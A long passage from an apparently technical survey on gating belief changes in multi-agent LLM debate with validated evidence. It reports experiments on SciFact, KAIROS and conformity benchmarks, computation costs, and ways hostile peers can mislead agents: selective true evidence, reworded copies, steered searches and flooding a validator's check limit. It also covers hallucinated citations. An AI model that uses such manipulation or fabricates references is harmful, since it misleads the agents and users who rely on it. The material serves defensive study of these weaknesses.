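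An exact quote can also mislead by leaving out context. Suppose a page states, "Until 1980, astronomers believed that Titan was the largest moon in the solar system." A peer could quote only "Titan was the largest moon in the solar system" and pass the check. The validator should therefore retrieve the whole sentence from the source, and preferably the paragraph, before testing whether it supports the claim.

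#### Retrieved passages

Gates usually test support with an entailment model, which takes a passage and a statement and labels the statement as implied by the passage, contradicted by it, or neither. Alqithami's procedure accepts a label only if the model's confidence is above a fixed threshold. It also fixes the model version so that an auditor can repeat the test and get the same label.

The wording of the statement affects whether a passage counts as evidence for it. A passage that reads "Ganymede is wider than Titan" does not imply that Ganymede is the largest moon in the solar system, because it leaves out the other moons. A strict validator would label it as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim. If Ganymede and Titan are the only possible answers, the designer can have the router test the statement "Ganymede is larger than Titan" instead, which the same passage supports.

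Alqithami tried this kind of evidence on 200 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. The gain over ungated agents was too small to rule out chance.

#### Programs, calculations and proofs

Evidence from a tool is often stronger because the validator can repeat the work instead of interpreting a text. In the gem problem from Du and colleagues, a peer could attach the calculation 175 + 140 + 280 = 595, which a calculator would confirm. But a calculator would also confirm 175 + 210 + 420 = 805, the result of adding 35 rubies instead of subtracting them, so the validator also has to compare the calculation with the question.

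For a coding problem, the evidence can be a program and the tests it passes. Suppose a peer submits a program to find the largest number in a list. The program starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. It passes every test with positive numbers but returns 0 for the list −5, −2, −9. The router or the designer should supply the tests, because a peer could leave out the ones its program fails.

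Logic puzzles allow a complete check. In the puzzle from Wu and colleagues, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is. A short program can try all eight combinations of true and false for the three statements and find that only two fit what Violet and Olivia say. Olivia's statement is false in both, so she can't be a knight. An agent too weak to follow the argument for this correction could still accept it by relying on the program's result.

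A proof checker can verify a mathematical claim that has too many cases to try. The peer writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. Someone still has to translate the question into that language, and if they translate it incorrectly, the checker would still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The router can rerun a calculation or a proof check and should get the same output. A web search may return different pages an hour later, so the system has to store the original result with its signature. Alqithami's experiments used simulated items and retrieved passages, so they don't show how well the contract works with programs, calculators or proof checkers.

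A contract can accept several kinds of evidence and give them different weights. Alqithami proposed, but did not test, a contract for checking news in which a fact-checking tool's result outranks a retrieved passage. The passage must also be recent, and it allows only a smaller change.

No contract can anticipate every useful item. A peer in the moon debate might attach a photograph with a scale when the contract mentions only text and calculations. Alqithami recommends a low-priority rule for valid items that fit no other trigger. Under this rule, the router keeps the leading answer or slightly lowers its confidence. Letting the router ask a person or call another tool would require extending the contract.

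## How wrong claims pass a gate that checks evidence

Under a contract, an agent's official answer changes only when a valid evidence item arrives, but the new answer can still be wrong. Alqithami proved that if the fallback never changes the leading answer, an agent that starts with the correct answer can first lose it in only five ways.

### Five ways to lose a correct answer

In the first two examples, the official answer is Ganymede, with a probability of 0.60, and Titan has the other 0.40.

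1. **Faulty execution.** The router doesn't make the change that the contract prescribes. An item that supports Ganymede should multiply its odds by 4, but a programming error makes the router divide them by 4. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.375, a probability of 27%, and Titan becomes the official answer.
2. **An invalid certificate.** The certificate is the router's record of the rule it applied and the items that permitted the change. Suppose the contract ranks database results above web pages, and a message contains a database result for Ganymede and a web page for Titan. A router that ignores the ranking could apply the rule for web pages and switch to Titan.
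3. **Stale or misapplied evidence.** The item is genuine but belongs to another time or another question. A page saved in February 2023 gives Jupiter more known moons than Saturn, which was correct until astronomers announced dozens of new moons of Saturn that May. An agent that correctly answers Saturn today would switch to Jupiter if it accepted the old page.
4. **False evidence.** The item passes the checks but supports a wrong answer. The source may be wrong, like the 1970s textbook that calls Titan the largest moon, or the validator may misread a correct source. An expiry date won't stop the textbook if it runs from the moment of retrieval and the peer retrieved the page this morning.
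5. **A bad update rule.** The items are true and correctly labelled, but the rule draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose Ganymede has a probability of 0.45, Titan 0.35 and Callisto 0.20, and a true item rules out Callisto. Dividing Callisto's share in proportion would raise Ganymede to 0.56. A rule that gives the whole share to the next answer on the list could raise Titan to 0.55 instead.

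Several of these failures can occur at once. An auditor with a complete log can check the execution, the certificate and the dates, but has to know the right answer to tell whether an item was false. The classification leaves out agents that start with a wrong answer and never receive the evidence to correct it.

Software can catch stale and misapplied evidence fairly reliably. Alqithami took 108 labelled items and altered their content, their age or the question they belonged to. The full gate rejected every altered item, while versions without the relevant check accepted them all. However, the content check used a hash without a secret key, so an attacker who replaced an item could calculate a new hash. The experiment that produced these items shows that false evidence is harder to catch.

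### A test on scientific claims

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to classify 200 claims from SciFact as supported by research, contradicted by it or lacking enough information to judge. The correct answer was "supported" for 82 claims, "contradicted" for 41 and "not enough information" for 77.

The model first answered alone. A search program then chose eight abstracts from a collection of 5,183 and took two sentences from each. In some runs, the model also read three messages opposing its first answer. If that answer was "too little information", the messages argued for one of the other two answers. The same model wrote all three messages in one call, so they didn't come from separate agents or sources. They were supposed to contain no evidence, but some mentioned unidentified studies.

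The validator, a small entailment model, labelled the claim as supported or contradicted only if its highest score reached 0.90, and otherwise it abstained.

After the model had read both the passages and the messages, the full gate accepted its answer only if the validator's label agreed with it, the model had cited the document behind the label, and the item was intact, current and attached to the right claim. Otherwise the model's first answer stood. In the table, harmful and beneficial changes are relative to that first answer.

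| Procedure | Accuracy | Harmful changes | Beneficial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Passages | 61.5% | 20 | 45 |
| Majority pressure | 23.5% | 89 | 38 |
| Passages and majority pressure | 33.5% | 70 | 39 |
| Gate that accepts any citation of a retrieved document | 33.5% | 69 | 38 |
| Validator's label alone | 50.0% | 26 | 28 |
| Full gate | 53.0% | 12 | 20 |
| Full gate, with the answer under majority pressure as fallback | 29.5% | 81 | 42 |

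The full gate blocked 58 of the 70 harmful changes (83%) and 19 of the 39 beneficial ones (49%), so it blocked harmful changes at a higher rate. But its accuracy was only 4 points above that of the model alone (95% interval −1.5 to 9.5 points), and 200 claims are too few to establish a gain of that size. The model did best when it read the passages without any peer messages. If a designer can have agents read the evidence before they read each other's messages, that may help more than a gate.

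Accuracy depends heavily on the fallback. The version in the last row accepted exactly the same answers as the full gate, but after a refusal it used the answer the model had given under majority pressure, and accuracy fell to 29.5%.

The full gate accepted 51 answers, 36 of which differed from the model's first answer. Of these 36 changes, 20 corrected a wrong answer, 12 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 4 replaced one wrong answer with another. All 12 harmful changes relied on false evidence, because the validator's label agreed with the wrong answer.

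The validator was weak, labelling 108 of the 200 claims and getting only 54 right. Alqithami had tried 45 settings on separate claims, but none reached the target of 80% correct labels. The search for abstracts was probably a smaller problem, since it found at least one relevant abstract for 91.1% of the 123 claims that had any, although the two sentences it took may have missed the important passage.

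The gate also could not accept a correction to "too little information", the right answer for 77 claims. The validator's abstention did not count as evidence, so the gate could only preserve that answer when the model had started with it.

### Why a citation is not enough

The gate that accepted any citation let through 196 of the 200 answers, 132 of them wrong. Qwen2.5-7B tends to cite documents whether or not it is given any. When it answered alone, with no passages, 120 of its 200 answers still cited documents.

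After reading the passages and the messages, the model gave 67 right answers and 133 wrong ones. The citation gate accepted 64 of the right answers (96%) and 132 of the wrong ones (99%). The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was slightly below 1, so a citation was no evidence that the answer was right. The full gate accepted 31 of the right answers (46%) and 20 of the wrong ones (15%), a ratio of about 3.

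The citation gate at least required a document that the search had retrieved, whereas a gate that accepts any reference can also admit invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to invented titles. Newer models still invent references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) mentions a 2026 benchmark of 13 models in which each model hallucinated between 14% and 95% of its references.

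Hallucinated references also get past human reviewers. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences found them in 0.28% of the 2024 papers and 2.59% of the 2025 papers.

Requiring recent sources could make fabrication more likely. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invalid references rose with the publication year the model gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Training data contains few papers from the last years before a model's training cutoff and none from later, so the model may have few real recent papers to cite.

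The validator can look up each reference in a database, but it has to allow for small mistakes because models also cite real papers with the wrong year or authors. An exact-match search would reject these along with hallucinated references. A looser search might find the wrong paper, so the validator should take the text from the database, not from the peer's message, and test whether that text supports the claim. Asking the model for its references again can help flag hallucinated ones, because valid references recurred more consistently in *GhostCite*, but a reference that recurs may still be false.

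Even a perfect lookup proves only that the source exists. Alqithami uses the term "citation laundering" for citing a genuine source whose content is irrelevant to the claim, such as the encyclopaedia entry that says only that Titan is Saturn's largest moon.

An unchecked source can also influence the agent that reads the message, even if the router ignores the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give a piece of evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms where the evidence came from.

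### How many items to demand

If one item of evidence may be wrong, a designer might require several. Alqithami tested this in 400 simulated trials with 25 agents, again represented by numbers. There were two possible answers, and only 25.8% of the agents started with the right one. Five agents each held one item, and the agents passed the items on for eight rounds.

All five sources were correct, but the validator had a 20% chance of mislabelling each item, and a mislabelled item counted as support for the wrong answer. In one version the validator erred on each item independently, and in the other a single error reversed all five labels. The router applied the rule from the moon example, with a factor of 4 per item, but only if one answer had more supporting items than the other and at least the required number.

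| Items required | Accuracy, separate errors | Accuracy, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 51.1% | 84.0% |

With separate errors, a majority of the five labels is correct 94% of the time. A gate that requires five matching items lets the agents use the labels only when all five agree. The probability that all five are correct is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and they are almost never all wrong. In the other 67% of trials, the agents keep their first answers, which are correct about 26% of the time. Expected accuracy is therefore about 33% + 0.67 × 26% = 50%, close to the simulated result.

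Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of items grows. With ten items and the same error rate, all the labels would be right in 11% of trials (0.8¹⁰).

Requiring three items made no difference to the final accuracy, because once all five items have arrived, the side with more of them always has at least three. A rule with the same weights and no minimum was equally accurate, so the 91.5% reflects the value of the evidence and doesn't show that the gate helped.

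The factor of 4 suits a 20% error rate, because a label that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. At a 50% error rate, the labels are no better than chance and the factor should be 1.

Alqithami also ran that case with the factor still at 4 and three items required. The agents' probabilities became less accurate, with their average squared error rising from 0.379 without communication to 0.439 with separate labelling errors. The share of right answers still increased, which is unsurprising when most agents begin with a wrong answer and random labels move some of them.

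When one error reverses all the labels, requiring more items can't help, because the wrong labels agree with each other just as correct ones would. Suppose an agent gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5, and each label multiplies the odds by 4. Five wrong labels raise the odds to 1.5 × 4⁵ = 1,536, which makes the agent 99.9% confident in the wrong answer. If the router treated the five labels as one, the odds would be 6 and the confidence 86%. The agent would still favor the wrong answer, but later evidence could correct it much more easily.

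### Several citations of one source

Items that look different can still share an error, as with the three web pages that copied one textbook. One validator may also misread three similar passages in the same way, and agents can share a model, a document collection or a tool. Batra and colleagues estimated that, after twelve rounds of debate, three agents together had the error-correcting weight of only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered without peers. A router that treated the three agents' judgements as three items would count nearly the same judgement three times.

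The simplest remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using artificial problems with two possible answers, whose correct probabilities they could calculate exactly. A single report was right 65% of the time. Three independent reports favoring an answer should raise its probability from 50% to 86%, while three copies of one report should raise it only to 65%.

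Shao and colleagues detected no difference on their preregistered measure of grouping, with an estimate of 0.0004 and a 95% interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031. They point out that a model that already discounts repeated sources without the instruction has little to gain from it.

A program can remove near-identical passages before the router counts them, but it may miss reworded copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes work by Lee and Kim (2026) in which varied wording evaded such filters and made it appear that there were several confirmations.

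Li and colleagues propose tracing each item to its origin, which avoids this problem but works only if the origin is recorded. A web page that takes a figure from an old textbook without citing it will look like a separate source.

Li and colleagues also propose giving a group's agreement less weight when it may not be genuine. They multiply the weight by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how independent the sources are, the evidence behind the claim, signs of coordination, and whether the agreement extends across groups. Ten agents that repeat one page would then have little effect. The formula doesn't specify how to combine the four scores, so a designer would still have to work out how much each should count.

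Another option is to ask several validators and require a minimum number to approve the item. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each of five validators, independently of the others. Requiring three of the five to approve reduces the attacker's chance of success from 10% with a single validator to 0.9%. Alqithami warns that this calculation assumes the honest validators never approve the false claim. If all five read the same misleading page, they may all approve the claim without any attack.

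Copies may matter less when a language model reads them than when a router counts them. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models up to five copies of one document. Identical copies mostly didn't change how correct the models' answers were, and neither did paraphrased ones, apart from small gains for the smallest model and some small losses for larger ones. But the models saw only copies of a single document, so the result doesn't show what happens when five copies of a wrong page appear alongside one correct page.

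### True evidence that misleads

A peer can also mislead an agent using only true statements. Suppose five equally good trials have tested a cold remedy, and two found that it works while three found that it doesn't. If each trial shifts the odds by a factor of 4, an agent that starts at 50% should end at 20%. If a peer forwards only the two favorable trials, the agent ends at 94%. The router's log will contain two genuine, correctly labelled items but not the other three. The five-way classification still counts the two forwarded trials as false evidence, because its definition covers any item that supports a wrong answer, even if the item is true.

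Selection can also happen without any intention to deceive. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) compared transplant centres' patient handbooks and found that they disagree. Two systems that retrieve different handbooks may therefore give different answers, and both can cite a reputable source. If a gate accepts the first valid item, the answer depends on which handbook arrived first.

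True statements can also suggest a conclusion that none of them establishes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make the claim plausible, but all of them could be true while the airport is open. An official closure notice would establish the claim.

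The researchers showed 14 models selections of factual posts that hinted at rumors about six real news events. Twelve of the models accepted the rumors more than 65% of the time. Adding agents did not solve the problem, because they all read the same posts. A majority vote among five agents still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge that could read the posts and all five agents' reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

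Hu and colleagues then tested a remedy that resembles an evidence gate. A language model classified each post by whether it would establish the claim, only make it plausible, count against it or be irrelevant. If the posts strongly promoted a claim but none established it, the agent received a warning. The agent could also answer "uncertain", which the original procedure did not allow. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models and two versions of the test, one with real names and the other with fictional names.

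These gains look less impressive compared with an agent that accepts nothing. Such an agent would have scored 66.4%, because the test contained 158 rumors and 80 true claims. With the check, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% in the version with fictional names and lower in the version with real names. Some of the improvement may come from the new option to answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumor.

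The check also examined posts one at a time, so it could not detect a claim that follows from several posts together. With real names, it found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, so a gate that refused every claim without such support would have blocked most of the true ones.

The check doesn't catch the wrong claim about the cold remedy, because each of the two trials directly supports it. Only a search for the missing trials would correct the answer.

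### Searches steered by peers

Peers can influence that search too. An agent that has read three messages in favor of Titan might search for "evidence that Titan is the largest moon" instead of "diameters of the largest moons". Every page it finds could be authentic, and the router would treat the pages as independent evidence even though the peers' messages helped select them.

In the SciFact experiment's version of this, the model wrote its search query after reading the majority's messages, which changed all 200 queries. The steered and neutral searches shared about five of their eight documents on average. The full gate's accuracy was 52.0% with the steered queries and 53.0% with the neutral ones, a difference of two claims. The steered search found a relevant abstract for 91.9% of the claims that had one, about as often as the neutral search.

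So steering did little damage here, but the test was mild. The collection contained only scientific abstracts, and nobody designed the messages to produce misleading searches. The effect could be larger on the open web, where an attacker can publish pages for an agent to find.

Alqithami proposes that each item carry the query that produced it, and that the router accept the item only if the query followed a policy fixed in advance. The policy could require a search for evidence against the claim as well as for it, and a record of everything each search returned. For the cold remedy, the router would then refuse the two favorable trials until someone had searched for unfavorable ones, and the log would show whether anyone had left out unfavorable trials. He has not implemented or tested this rule.

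## What a gate costs in lost corrections, computation and delay

A gate that blocks wrong answers will also block some correct ones. Running the gate takes computation, and it can delay a correction that it would eventually allow. Designers have to weigh these losses against the errors the gate prevents.

### The break-even condition

Consider a team that debates without a gate. Some of its agents give up correct answers, and others correct wrong ones. Now add a gate that blocks *h* of the harmful changes and *b* of the beneficial ones, and let each agent keep its old answer after a refusal. Every blocked harmful change adds one correct answer to the total, and every blocked beneficial change removes one, so

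correct answers with the gate − correct answers without it = *h* − *b*.

The gate raises accuracy only if *h* is larger than *b*. Blocking a change from one wrong answer to another makes no difference.

The same condition can be written in shares. If the ungated debate produces *H* harmful and *B* beneficial changes, the gate raises accuracy only if

share of harmful changes blocked ÷ share of beneficial changes blocked > *B* ÷ *H*.

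When a debate corrects twice as many answers as it makes wrong, a gate must block harmful changes at more than twice the rate of beneficial ones to improve accuracy. Even a gate that refuses changes at random will help on average if the debate makes more answers wrong than it corrects, so improving on such a debate is weak evidence that a gate can recognise good support.

A gate should also do better than agents that never debate, which requires it to let through more beneficial changes than harmful ones. Alqithami's full gate did so on SciFact, with 8 more correct answers than the model alone, though that lead could be due to chance. It also had 39 more than the model that read the passages and the majority's messages, but 17 fewer than the model that read the passages without any messages. The gate was right on 22 claims that this last model got wrong, and wrong on 39 that the model got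 right.

### Blocking every change

The strictest possible gate rejects every claim from other agents. Alqithami used GPT-4o's recorded answers to 3,000 questions from KAIROS, the peer-pressure benchmark, to calculate the effect of such a gate. The table counts changes from the answers the model gave alone.

| Condition | Accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
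|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 72.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With peers | 67.8% | 411 | 273 | 154 |
| With peers and reflection | 69.8% | 327 | 249 | 121 |
| With peers, reflection and the gate | 72.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the messages carried a valid evidence item, so the gate refused all 697 changes in the third row. It blocked 327 harmful changes and 249 beneficial ones, for a net gain of 78 correct answers, or 2.6 percentage points. This only restored the accuracy the model had before it read any messages, which a designer could have kept with less computation by not sending them.

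During the discussion, GPT-4o gave up 15.1% of its 2,172 right answers and corrected 30.1% of its 828 wrong ones, so it was not following its peers blindly. Accuracy still fell because the model started with 2.6 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

At those two rates, a discussion gains as many correct answers as it loses when about 67% of the first answers are right. If only 60% of GPT-4o's first answers had been right, discussion would have lost about 271 correct answers and corrected about 361 wrong ones, so a gate that refused everything would have left it with about 90 fewer correct answers. The rates would probably change on harder questions too, but an agent that is usually right has more to gain from a strict gate than one that is often wrong.

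Although reflection is only an instruction, it reduced harmful changes by 84 and beneficial ones by 24, so it passed the break-even test by 60 answers. However, the KAIROS data include no run in which the model reconsidered without peers, so some of the changes in every row may not be due to peers.

### Resistance and receptivity

Many tests of instructions against conformity use only peers that are wrong, so they can't measure lost corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, against both correct and incorrect peers. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions without answer options.

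Each model first answered every question alone. The researchers then told it that four other AI assistants had all given the same answer, which differed from its own. The assistants' answers were scripted and came without reasons. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that the model kept after the four gave a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that the model changed to the correct one after the four gave it.

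Without further instruction, average resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA. Average receptivity was 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3% on the same benchmarks. The models therefore followed both correct and incorrect peers most on SimpleQA, where a model has little means of checking an answer.

Hussain and Nielbo then compared six methods, four from earlier work and two of their own:

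- Devil's Advocate makes one of the four peers disagree with the rest and name another wrong answer.
- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the facts and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection asks the model to reconsider the question on its merits.
- Anchored Reconsideration, the closest of the six to an evidence gate, permits a change only if the model can identify a specific reason why the peers are right and it is wrong.
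- Reasoning-first asks the model to work through the question step by step, with up to 2,048 tokens.

The first five demand an immediate answer. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to or took from resistance and receptivity.

| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
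| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity and found that the five immediate-answer methods and the untreated models fell close to a downward-sloping line on each test, which they call a frontier. The line explains 88% of the variation in resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. On MMLU, each extra point of resistance comes with a loss of about two points of receptivity. The five methods make a model trust its own answer more, but they don't help it tell correct peers from wrong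 ones.

Reflection can lose a larger share of corrections than the share of correct answers it saves and still raise accuracy, if the model is right often enough on its own. Suppose a model answers 100 MMLU questions and gets 75 right alone, roughly the average here. If it saw four wrong peers whenever it was right and four right peers whenever it was wrong, Reflection would save 5.9 correct answers (7.9% of 75) and lose 3.8 corrections (15.3% of 25), a net gain of about 2 correct answers. On GPQA, where the models averaged 36.9%, it would save 3.1 and lose 10.1, a net loss of about 7.

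When an agent in Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o debates was wrong and kept its answer in the no-peer control, most of its peers were right in only 11.3% of cases. But when the researchers gave 250 such agents four peer answers without reasons, 89.2% ended up right if three of the four answers were correct, compared with 14.0% if only one was. A gate that refuses every unsupported answer would prevent nearly all of these corrections.

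On MMLU, the models largely disregarded the Anchored Reconsideration rule. The peers gave no reasons, so following the rule as worded would have meant refusing nearly every change, with resistance near 100% and receptivity near zero. Instead, resistance was 79.8% and receptivity 48.9%. The models also had no room to look for a specific reason, because they had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The experiment is good evidence that a one-sentence rule like this makes a weak gate when the model must answer at once, but it can't show how the rule would work if the peers supplied evidence.

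In the study's only condition with a stated reason, the four wrong peers added that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", and adoption of their answer on MMLU rose from 22.8% to 24.9%. When they said instead that they were absolutely certain, adoption fell to 18.6%.

#### When reasoning improves both

Reasoning-first was the only method that raised both averages on MMLU, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the 57 MMLU subjects into 20 whose answers a model can usually derive, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

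| Subjects | Measure | No instruction | Reasoning-first | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | Resistance | 70.7% | 77.9% | +7.2 (+2.0 to +12.4) |
| Derivable | Receptivity | 62.9% | 72.5% | +9.6 (+0.4 to +19.2) |
| Recall | Resistance | 76.3% | 77.1% | +0.9 (−4.1 to +6.4) |
| Recall | Receptivity | 57.9% | 56.7% | −1.3 (−7.4 to +5.0) |

Average accuracy was lower on the derivable subjects (66.0%) than on the others (79.2%), so the gains weren't simply due to easier questions. A derivation gives the model information that its peers' answers don't contain, but it has to be a good one. Many GPQA questions can also be derived, but these models seldom managed it. On GPQA, reasoning increased resistance and reduced receptivity, as the other methods did.

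The researchers set the criterion for separating the two groups after seeing the results of the three tests. A rater who knew nothing about the study applied the written criterion and agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects. The difference between the groups also appeared in each half of the subject list. Only tests on new subjects or new models could rule out a pattern peculiar to this data.

The gain in receptivity is harder to interpret because the models gave their first answers immediately, and no run had them reason step by step without peers. A model that first guessed wrong and then worked out the correct answer counts as receptive, even if it would have found that answer without peers. The correction is just as valuable, but it may reflect better problem-solving rather than better judgement of peers.

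Hussain and Nielbo expect retrieval or a tool call to do better than reasoning where the model can't derive the answer, but they did not test this. Alqithami's gate on SciFact allows a rough comparison. Under majority pressure with passages, Qwen2.5-7B kept 28.6% of its right answers and corrected 38.2% of its wrong ones. The gate raised the first figure to 87.8% and lowered the second to 19.6%. It therefore gained 59 points of resistance and lost 19 points of corrections, a much better trade-off than any of the five immediate-answer methods achieved on MMLU. Reasoning-first did not reduce receptivity on MMLU, but its gains were small. The two experiments differ in too many ways to rank the methods directly, and the SciFact messages did not always favour the correct answer when the model was wrong.

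### Warning the agents most likely to switch

A gate might lose fewer corrections if it applied only to agents about to make a mistake. Hao and colleagues tried to identify these agents in advance. Their statistical model used information available after the first answers, such as an agent's confidence and how many peers agreed with it, to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer. It ranked a random adopter above a random non-adopter about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For harmful adoption alone, the figure was only 66%.

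The researchers then reran the 20% of cases with the highest predicted risk of adoption, using a prompt that encouraged the agent to judge independently. Harmful adoption fell by 1.44 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.12. Across the 1,040 cases, that meant about 15 fewer harmful adoptions and 22 fewer beneficial ones, a net loss of about seven correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points, but the 95% interval ran from −3.46 to +2.02, so there was no detectable gain or loss. The largest drop, 5.48 points, was in switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

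The same kind of warning worked very well when the researchers used the answer key to choose which agents to warn. From the agents that were right at first and had kept their answer without peers, they warned the 20% with the highest risk. Harmful adoption fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6. The warning could not block any corrections because every agent in this group had started with a correct answer.

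The prediction identified the agents that were about to change their answers, but a working system also needs a way to tell whether each change would be toward a correct or a wrong answer. The first answers contain little information about that. Evidence could provide it if the validator accepts support for correct answers more often than for wrong ones.

### What the messages cost

Debate uses computation before any validator runs. Hao and colleagues measured the average number of tokens that five GPT-4o agents used per question across 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions.

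| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote of five agents | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after reading peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading the peers' reasoning took 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone and gave the same accuracy. It corrected 107 wrong group answers but made 107 correct ones wrong.

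The last two rows also show how much the loosest evidence gate adds. Requiring peers to give reasons for their answers, instead of exchanging answers alone, raises the total by about 55% in this set-up. A short quotation or a calculator's output could add much less than a paragraph of reasoning, but an agent still has to find or produce it.

A gate can also change how long the debate lasts. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) reports that agents that reinforce each other's answers instead of examining them need extra rounds to reach consensus, which uses more computation. A gate that discouraged this behavior might save those rounds. But the stubborn agents in the experiments by Du and colleagues debated for longer. A team that stops only when everyone agrees may never stop if its gate keeps blocking changes, so it needs a limit on the number of rounds.

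### Waiting for evidence

A validator can fail to recognise a valid item because a request times out, a limit on requests cuts it off or a cautious program can't read the format. Let *q* be the probability that it misses the item in any one round. It succeeds in the first round with probability 1 − *q*, in the second with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and so on, which gives an average wait of

1 / (1 − *q*) rounds.

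Alqithami simulated a single agent with one persistent item of evidence, 2,000 times for each of six values of *q*. A correction took 1.25 rounds on average at *q* = 0.2 and five at *q* = 0.8. Raising *q* delayed the correct change, but the gate never allowed a change without a valid item.

In a short debate, delayed corrections often never happen. At *q* = 0.8, the probability that three rounds pass without a correction is 0.8³, or 51%. Requiring several items lengthens the delay. In the simulation with five items and a 20% labelling error rate, 49% of agents had never held the right answer after eight rounds when the rule required all five items, compared with 6% when it required three.

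The formula also assumes that the rounds are independent. A timeout may not recur, but an entailment model that misclassifies a passage will usually repeat the error. The agent then keeps its wrong answer until someone supplies a different passage or validator.

Evidence also takes time to spread. If agents pass on everything they have received, the number of rounds until everyone holds every item equals the longest distance between any two agents in the network. That is one round when every agent reads every other, and nine in a line of ten agents that each read only their neighbours. Limiting who reads whom saves tokens, but with a strict gate it can leave distant agents without the item they need to correct an error.

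### Checking the items

The router's work on each decision grows with the number of items, and how fast it grows depends on the rule.

The simplest case is a message with *N* items, only one of which is relevant. A router that checks everything makes *N* checks. If it can stop as soon as it finds the relevant item, and the order is random, it makes (*N* + 1)/2 checks on average, or 50 for 99 items. A hostile peer can remove this saving by putting the relevant item last. Stopping early is safe only when the item satisfies the highest-ranked rule, because before applying a lower rule, the router has to check that no remaining item triggers a higher one.

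Rules that depend on several items together can take far more computation to check. Suppose a rule needs three items that fit together in a particular way, and a message contains 20. A simple search would try 20³ = 8,000 combinations. If the peer has to state which three items it relies on and what each one is for, the router needs to check only that combination. The peer then does the search, and it is better placed to identify the items its claim relies on.

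Alqithami recommends limiting the number of checks per round and using the fallback when the limit runs out. This keeps a flood of irrelevant items from stalling the system, but it gives a hostile peer another way to block a correction. The peer can send enough genuine but useless items to use up the limit before the router reaches the one needed for the correction. A separate limit for each sender would make this harder. The router can also avoid authenticating an unchanged item twice, although it still has to check that the item hasn't expired and belongs to the current question.

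These figures count checks, not seconds. Repeating an addition and running a language model over a long document each count as one check, but the second may take thousands of times longer. To predict the delay, a designer has to time the actual validator, including its slowest responses, because a debate round can't end until the last required check is finished.

### Debating and checking less often

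Hao and colleagues skipped the second round when the agents already agreed, so the 7,019 tokens per question in the table include that saving. The second round ran on 1,040 of the 4,900 questions and used about 16,600 tokens on each of them. Running it on every question would have raised the total to about 20,000 tokens per question, if the questions the agents agreed on had needed as many tokens in that round.

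Skipping debate when all the agents agree does not directly affect an evidence gate, since an agent has no reason to switch when its peers give the same answer. But the team loses the chance to discover a shared mistake. The published counts imply that all five agents agreed on a wrong answer to about 560 questions, nearly half of the 1,165 that the first vote got wrong. A designer who skips these debates could use some of the computation this frees to search for evidence on a random sample of unanimous answers.

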